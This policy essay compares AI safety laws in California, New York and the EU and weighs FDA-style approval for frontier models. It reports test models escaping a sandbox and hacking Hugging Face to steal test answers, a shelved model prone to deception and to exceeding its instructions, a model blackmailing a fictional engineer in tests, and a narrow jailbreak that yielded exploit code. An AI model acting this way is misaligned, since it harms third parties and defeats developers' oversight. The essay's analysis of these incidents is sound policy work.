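Both state laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The EU uses a broader concept, "systemic risk".

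All three measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Companies with the full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
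| Tests | None named; the developer follows its own framework | Same | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing |
| Documents | A safety framework on ten topics | Same topics, "in detail" | Technical documentation; under the Code, a framework and a report on each model |
| Sent to an authority | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Incident reports; under the Code, the framework and model reports |
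| Published | The framework, and a transparency report with each release | Same | A summary of the training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days for a first report |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
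| Protection for staff | Employees who work on critical safety risks | None in the act | The EU's general whistleblower law |

In both states, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model still has to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each release. But the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers, so a well-funded startup with little revenue could train one of the most capable models in the world and face no fine under these provisions for hiding an incident.

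### A standard the developer writes for itself

The safety framework is the central document in both state laws. It must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures unreleased models against theft. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must publish and follow the framework.

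This is close to self-certification, except that a frontier developer also writes the standard it judges its own model against. Unlike a carmaker, it must publish a summary of its assessments.

Fining developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to running 20 named tests before every release breaks the law if it runs 19, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a commitment to "appropriate testing". New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" may discourage such vague commitments, depending on how strictly the state interprets it.

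A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex shows that compliance can depend on how a developer words its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3 Codex, which had reached that level, without those safeguards. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe this one could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

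The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published a framework. But it could only compare OpenAI's promises with OpenAI's own account of what it had done. Settling the dispute would require the evidence about the model's autonomy, which SB 53 gives watchdogs no right to see. Only the state attorney general can sue for a fine.

Developers can also loosen a framework. SB 53 requires them to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it does not let the state reject the change. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades leading AI companies on safety, has warned that many of these companies are quietly walking back their commitments.

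### Two frameworks compared

Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first frameworks in 2023, and the 2025 versions show how far two such documents can differ.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI development. A model rated "High" in one of these areas needed safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needed them during development.

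Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research. It had no formal threshold for cyberattacks but listed them as an area that needed further study.

Two models with equal hacking ability could therefore have triggered new safeguards at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, and both companies could truthfully have said they followed their frameworks. As with disengagements, outsiders can follow one company over time more easily than they can compare several companies.

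### What the laws added

According to SB 53's own findings, the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice before the law passed, but not all developers provided consistent and sufficient reporting.

The same was true of model reports, often called system cards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a report of more than 100 pages that described tests in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer. A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it released a preview of the model.

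SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A delay like Google's would now be illegal for a covered model. But the minimum content is modest. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outsiders took part, and other steps it took under its framework. The law doesn't require the number of test runs, the raw scores or a description of the methods. An existing system card counts if it covers the listed points.

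Independent assessments in 2025 found large gaps in what AI developers disclosed. In the Future of Life Institute's summer index, only three of seven developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, gave companies an average of about 40 points out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. The index also covers matters such as training data and energy use, and its criteria had changed, so the drop doesn't mean that safety reporting declined by a third.

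Both assessments came before SB 53 took effect, so they give a baseline. But the Institute's 2026 warning about weakened commitments does not show what would have happened without the law.

The law's clearest additions are legal consequences and confidential reports. A developer can now be fined for ignoring its framework or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

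Those summaries cover risks that are otherwise very hard for outsiders to see, because a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to include their risk assessments for internal models in public documents. Late amendments removed this requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the enacted law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

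The word "any" also limits the duty to assessments that the developer has carried out. A large developer can't ignore internal risks completely, because its framework has to explain how it assesses them, but it can plan fewer or less thorough assessments and then have less to send. Polinsky and Shavell's warning that a duty to disclose results can discourage optional testing applies here. The EU rule is less vulnerable to this problem because it makes evaluation itself compulsory.

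Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual anonymized and aggregated summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, which will give the public its first official figures. New York's first summary is due a year later. Because there are only a handful of large developers, specific details could identify the company, so both states may have to leave out much of what would make the summaries useful.

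### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reported that the attack was essentially an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given the models, and that about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI had instructed the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

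At a legislative hearing on August 10, a Cal OES official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Going through the law's four types of critical safety incident shows why:

- **Access to or theft of model weights.** Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and someone who copies them has the model. But a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.
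- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The harm has to result from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Cal OES evidently did not think this incident qualified.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI did lose control of its models, but this counts only if someone is killed or hurt.
- **Deception against the developer.** This is the only type that requires no actual harm. The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

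The last type comes closest. A cybersecurity test is not obviously designed to elicit deception against OpenAI, so the exception might not have applied. But a model can break out through a software flaw without deceiving anyone, and the developer first judges whether a breakout shows enough additional risk.

The definition of weight theft may leave an even larger gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under that definition. If the theft later led to injuries, a report would come too late to prevent them.

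New York covers the same four types of incident, so its shorter deadline would not have applied to the hack either. The deadline would matter more for incidents that qualify. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, while New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Even if SB 53 had covered the hack, OpenAI could have argued that its time to report began only when it made that connection, much as Ford's did with its BlueCruise crashes.

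The EU's reporting duty also depends on the definition of a "serious incident", as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out. The Act's list includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. It doesn't require dozens of victims or $1 billion in damage. The Code gives developers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. The Hugging Face hack looks more like these incidents than those in California's law, but it is less clear whether the EU duty covers a model still in internal testing.

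OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. These voluntary disclosures produced important evidence that the law did not. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret. A breakout that no outsider notices would be a better test of whether developers report voluntarily.

OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards the narrower version as a mistake. Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

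### How much the fines deter

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million gives a large developer little reason to report an incident it could hide. If honest reporting costs $10 million, the same calculation as for a hidden vehicle fault shows that the fine deters hiding only when the chance of discovery is above 91 percent. The earlier draft's $10 million maximum would have lowered that threshold to 50 percent. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, so even a 2 percent chance of discovery could be enough to deter hiding.

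These maximum fines apply to each violation, and a cover-up could involve several. A developer that lied about a serious incident would also lose customers and political goodwill. Still, the American fines are probably too small on their own to influence a large developer much, especially when an incident happens inside the company and leaves no outside victim to report it.

### Who can speak up

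Employees may be the only people who know about such an incident. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law.

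A large developer must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except that no one accused in a report receives it. If a dispute reaches court, the employee must show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

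California's whistleblower protection leaves out many potential witnesses. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility, including one that removed contractors. Because eligibility depends on responsibility for risk, an engineer who maintains the training computers and sees a dangerous failure may also be excluded. At Cruise, more than 100 employees knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian before the company briefed officials, and many of them would probably not have met such a test.

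SB 53 also protects disclosures only if they are made to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list journalists or Cal OES, which receives the incident reports. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports a legal violation to a government agency. But as the Hugging Face hack showed, a dangerous event may not involve a violation that an employee could report.

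New York's final law has no whistleblower section, although earlier drafts had one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered AI Act violations since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. None of these laws offers a reward like the one NHTSA paid the Hyundai engineer.

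### Is any of this approval?

New York's law requires large developers of frontier models to register with the state. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the final act, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The rule resembles a permit, but the statement contains no safety evidence, and the act sets no safety test that a developer must pass to file it. The state office that runs the registration can write further reporting rules and may use that power to ask for more.

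The EU comes closer to requiring approval. A developer that has signed the Code normally gives the Commission's AI Office its report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate the model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. But the company can release the model without waiting for the Commission to agree, so these powers resemble NHTSA's power to seek a recall more than the California DMV's power to refuse a permit.

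SB 53 has no approval step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while the government verifies what they claim. The law's provisions for verification are much weaker than its provisions for trust. It tells Cal OES to review incident reports, but gives it no power to inspect a developer or to demand the data behind a risk summary, as NHTSA demanded data from Tesla on its Cybercab.

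Lawmakers have begun to add checks on developers. California passed two audit laws in 2026. SB 813 creates state-recognized auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and AB 1405 sets up a registry for AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires an audit, according to Moses. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require large developers to hire a verifier every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks and whether their redactions were justified. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended mandatory independent testing and wider incident reporting, but these recommendations are not yet law.

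### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

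These statements are valuable evidence that OpenAI ran tests a model could fail, and that a failure could stop a planned release. But an outsider can't learn from them which tests the model failed, by how much, what the passing threshold was, or whether OpenAI still uses the model internally. "Didn't quite meet" suggests a narrow miss, while Jain's description could fit a much more serious problem.

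SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish any of this:

| Duty under SB 53 | Did it apply to the shelved model? |
|---|---|
| Transparency report | No, because it is due only when a developer makes a model available to others for use |
| Critical safety incident report | Probably not, because deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Yes, if OpenAI assessed catastrophic risk from using the model internally, but the summary is confidential |
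| Ban on misleading statements | Yes, for what OpenAI said about catastrophic risk, but it could have stayed silent |

New York's law would have had the same result if it had been in force. In the EU, the Code requires a model report only for models that developers put on the market, so a developer that shelves a model also avoids that report.

There are reasonable arguments against requiring developers to publish all their test results. Developers might run fewer tests if they had to publish every failure, and detailed results could help people misuse a model or defeat later tests. Reporting confidentially to a regulator would reduce both problems, though developers might still worry about what the regulator would do with the results.

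But tying disclosure to release distorts the public record, because the required model reports cover only models that their developers judged safe enough to release. A researcher who used those reports to estimate how often frontier models fail alignment tests would get too low a figure, because the worst failures may never appear in them.

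## Would an approval requirement produce better evidence about frontier models?

OpenAI did not have to tell the public which tests GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, or by how much. A drug company can't keep a failure private as easily, because it needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it gives a new drug to people. The agency therefore learns about trials of drugs that never reach the market. Some AI executives, researchers and legislators want a similar system for frontier models.

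Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a company must test a product before it can take the next step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. The argument that this would produce better evidence about frontier models has four premises:

1. Companies will run tests to get through the gate that they would otherwise skip.
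2. The regulator can define the product it is approving.
3. Tests before release reveal the harms that matter.
4. The regulator judges the results predictably, so companies know what they have to show.

Drug regulation gives good evidence that an approval requirement makes companies test their products. It is less clear that a regulator could define "frontier model", or that tests would find the worst harms such a model could cause. The US government expanded its testing of unreleased models in 2026 and began restricting some models, but its decisions have been hard to predict and mostly secret.

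### What the gate did for drug testing

In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid version of a common strep drug after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical found in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts. The next year Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until they had given the FDA evidence that it was safe. In 1962 Congress also required evidence that the drug worked.

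Drug companies test a drug on animals, then check its basic toxicity in people (Phase I), then study its safety and effectiveness in patients (Phases II and III). Carpenter and Ezell give two reasons why the approval requirement leads to so much testing. The FDA usually wants stronger evidence than a company would need to convince itself. Companies also earn the most from their newest drugs, so they want a good reputation with the agency that will review the next one. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so they would have a similar reason to maintain a good reputation with a regulator.

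An approval requirement also gives a company that would rather not know about a fault a reason to test for it. If the hypothetical robotaxi company couldn't carry passengers without running its construction-zone test, skipping the test would mean giving up its whole business.

### Weaker evidence after approval

Companies are slower to produce evidence about a product once they can sell it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study the drugs further, and another eight studies were awaiting FDA review.

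The FDA's accelerated approval program, which began in 1992, depends on such follow-up. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumor. It must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. In 35 of those cases, at least one trial was past its planned completion date.

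Confirmatory trials are sometimes delayed through no fault of the company, because patients may not want to risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. But the company also has little reason to hurry, because it is already earning money from the drug and the trial could end its sales. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Congress now lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

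A government that let developers release a model in return for a promise to test it later should expect the same problem. The problem might be worse for AI, because developers replace models so quickly that a late study could describe a model that few people still use.

### How long a company will keep testing

A stricter standard doesn't always lead to more testing. The economists Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani examined this in a 2019 model of drug approval. A company pays for tests, and each result raises or lowers the company's and the regulator's confidence that the product is good. The company can give up at any time, and the regulator approves the product once it is confident enough.

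Suppose both start with confidence q, the company gives up if confidence falls to s, and the regulator approves if it rises to S. Nobody can predict in advance which way the next result will move their confidence, so if the results arrive in small steps, the chance of approval is

(q − s)/(S − s)

The table applies this to an invented product with a 50 percent chance of being good. The points at which the company gives up are also invented, but as in the model, the company gives up sooner if approval is further away.

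| Confidence the regulator requires | Company gives up at | Chance of approval | Chance that the product is bad and goes on sale | Chance that the product is good and the company abandons it | Average amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| 95% | 35% | 25% | 1% | 26% | 96 |
| 99.9% | 50%, before the first test | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

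Requiring 80 percent confidence that a product is good before approving it produces a lot more evidence than having no standard. Raising the requirement to 95 percent keeps more bad products off the market, but average testing falls slightly because the company abandons weak candidates sooner. At 99.9 percent, the company doesn't try for approval, so nobody learns anything. Henry and Ottaviani find that if testing is expensive enough, society does better when the applicant has more control over the approval decision.

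In 2022 Henry and Ottaviani extended the analysis with Marco Loseto to include what people learn after a product goes on sale. They compared three regimes:

- **Approval:** the regulator decides how much evidence the company needs before release.
- **Withdrawal:** the company decides when to release the product, but the regulator can remove it after enough bad news.
- **Liability:** the company makes both decisions and pays for harm.

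They conclude that regulators who use approval should be lenient, because using a product after release also produces evidence, and a bad product can be taken off the market. Liability can discourage companies from offering products that mostly benefit others.

How far this applies to frontier models depends on whether developers can withdraw a model effectively after release. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers within hours, but it can't recall one whose weights anyone can download, and it can't undo a successful attack on a power grid. A stricter approval requirement therefore makes more sense for models that are openly released or could cause irreversible harm.

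The models of approval also assume that the regulator sees every test. This is nearly true of clinical trials, which involve hospitals, patients and months of work. But an AI developer can run a safety test 50 times over a weekend and submit the best result. Unless the regulator also learns about the other 49 runs, an approval requirement could make companies test more and still give the regulator misleading evidence.

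### What exactly would the regulator approve?

A drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients are about the same product. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier models are as easy to define. A developer, or a customer with access to the weights, can change a model's behavior by training it further. Other software can give the model tools and let it work for hours without supervision. A company that builds a service on someone else's model may create new risks without knowing enough about the model to test for them.

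Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations defending against cyberattacks. A regulator that approved only the underlying model would have learned little about the difference between them. It would have to consider the model, its safeguards and its users together.

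*Certified Safe* proposes a staged process based on how the FAA, the US aviation regulator, certifies aircraft designs. It would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a large computation threshold:

1. Before training, the company applies for authorization. It gives details of the model, a timetable and its expected capabilities, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
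2. During training, the regulator monitors progress and lists the requirements the model must meet. The company plans experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that states how the company may use it and which safety measures must continue.

The best feature of this design for producing evidence is that the regulator sets the requirements before anyone knows the results, so the company can't choose its tests afterward. Under the state laws now in force or coming into force, developers write their own frameworks instead. The regulator would also know about every covered model from the start, including any that its developer later shelved.

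*Certified Safe* acknowledges five major challenges for an approval requirement. Companies might use models without approval, for example internally. The regulator needs a complete list of requirements, and it also needs reliable experiments to test them. A computation threshold may be a poor way to separate dangerous models from safe ones. The process could also burden American developers too much.

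The proposal cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and the time of writing. That figure excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

### Frequent updates and internal use

The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a new version of an older aircraft. During development, Boeing gave its flight-control software more power to push the nose down, but the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements did not learn about the change in time. An approval process for AI models would have this problem much more often, because developers continually update their models and safeguards.

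Making companies wait for permission before every update would be dangerous when a developer discovers a way around its safeguards and needs to fix it immediately. But without any review of updates, the model people use could soon differ from the one that was approved.

The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices that contain software by approving in advance a manufacturer's plan for which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. A frontier developer could similarly get advance permission to tighten its safeguards, while further training or new tools would require new tests. Someone would still have to decide which changes matter enough to require new tests. California's DMV dropped a similar requirement for safety cases after commenters said that "material" changes were too hard to define.

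Requiring approval only at public release would also come too late for risks inside the company. For example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Drug regulation avoids part of this problem because a company needs permission before the first human trial, well before it can sell the drug. AI regulation might similarly require approval before a developer lets a new model work on the developer's code or connect to the internet.

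Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar requirement. He wants companies to pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and he wants mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). This would be difficult to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies that supply computing power might notice a large training run. But their records would not show what a developer's staff do with the finished model, so the regulator would need people or monitoring inside the company.

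### Would tests before release find the worst harms?

Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for. For example, researchers have studied liver damage for decades and can measure its early signs, estimate its probability and predict its effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the risk is below about one in 1,000 for similar patients.

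Carpenter and Ezell see two obstacles to doing this for frontier AI. People may be able to name a harm but have no sound way to estimate its probability, or they may fail to imagine the harm at all. Much AI testing relies on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in real use, in which case even a perfect test record would be weak evidence that it is safe.

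Attackers also make a model's safety harder to measure than a drug's. A trial can estimate how often a drug harms ordinary patients because the patients aren't trying to make it fail. People who want to misuse a model look for the rare prompts that get past its safeguards, and anyone who finds a way can share it with everyone else. The average result over thousands of test prompts therefore matters less than the worst result a determined attacker can get.

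The history of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, gives some support for requiring approval even when nobody knows which test to run. A German company sold the drug in Europe, and an American company applied to the FDA in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, found the safety evidence weak and kept asking for more data. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects, a harm that no required test had found. Kelsey's requests had delayed approval long enough for them to discover it, and thalidomide caused only 17 abnormal births in the United States.

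Delaying a new frontier model might achieve less, because there may be no equivalent in use elsewhere. A limited release to selected organizations could provide some early experience, but they are likely to be careful users. Their experience may not reveal how criminals would use the model or what happens when millions of people use it at once.

Tests before release are most useful for specific abilities, such as breaking into a particular kind of computer system. A successful attack proves the model can do it, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might succeed with better instructions or tools. An approval regime would probably improve knowledge of the dangers regulators already have in mind, but it could also make people too confident about the others.

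Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval requirement for AI. They point out that American drug regulation began in 1906 without a veto over most drugs and developed along with the science of clinical trials. Governments could start with lighter rules for AI and learn from them. The weakness, as they acknowledge, is that the most severe harms might happen while governments are still learning, and some might be hard to recover from.

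### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The US government started this learning process with voluntary tests. In May 2026 the Commerce Department added agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out the tests.

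On June 2, President Trump signed the order published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to set up a review process within 60 days:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
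3. A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

One section of the executive order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted only 14.

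This process could give the government valuable evidence before a release, but it differs from drug approval. The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become a covered model for that reason. The order sets a threshold for review, but it doesn't set a standard for passing or say what happens if the government finds a serious problem.

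The order gives CAISI no central role. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, reports suggested that some officials had pushed to put AI's national security risks under traditional national security agencies. Those agencies have hacking expertise that few civilian bodies can match, but they are used to working in secret.

The NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, objected that a company can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the label. The NSA decides on that label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The order attaches no duty to the label, but a company might find it hard to ignore a government decision that its model could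 be dangerous.

The agencies completed the framework for voluntary reviews by their August deadline. The White House had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the order classified the benchmarks and the threshold, but not the framework itself. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed a draft in Washington on August 4.

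There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and foreign governments could learn what American agencies worry about. Those concerns don't apply to the deadlines, the risk categories or the procedure for challenging a decision. Keeping these secret also favors the companies that attended the briefings. Open-source developers were mostly absent, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

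The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It recommends that government-funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Involving them would take extra time, but it would let someone outside the NSA check whether the benchmarks measure what they should.

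### Anthropic loses permission to serve its own models

Ten days after the order, long before the review framework was ready, the government used a different power, export controls, to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received a directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

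The letter did not describe the security concern in detail. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. In its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that other companies had also warned the government.

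Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Amazon's technique wasn't universal, and Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would probably exist, so the technique did not contradict the company's earlier test results. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a narrow jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model.

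Anthropic then tested other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, the technique gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

The government may have had a better argument than the public record shows. Fable's underlying model was far better at hacking than the comparison models, so even a minor jailbreak might have been a warning that a worse one was possible. Officials may also have had information they could not publish. But the Commerce Department didn't publicly explain its decision, and almost everything outsiders know about the technical dispute comes from Anthropic.

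On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for and fixing security problems, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW. Fable returned the next day.

| Evidence | Who produced it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to break Fable's safeguards before release | US and UK governments, private testers and Anthropic | The testers saw their own results; the public got Anthropic's summary |
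| Report on the jailbreak | Amazon | The government and Anthropic |
| Tests of the same tasks on eight other models | Anthropic | The public got the names of the models and the conclusion |
| Tests of the old and new safeguards | CAISI | The public got Anthropic's one-sentence account |
| Reasons for the restriction | Commerce Department | Anthropic received few details, and the public none directly from the government |

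The restriction did produce evidence quickly. A company whose main product is off the market has a strong reason to answer a regulator's questions. In 18 days, Anthropic compared Fable with other models and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

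The withdrawal also removed a model that Anthropic said it had made available to hundreds of millions of people. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Other developers could not tell from the episode which result would get their models withdrawn, since the government had published neither its standard nor its reasoning. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases.

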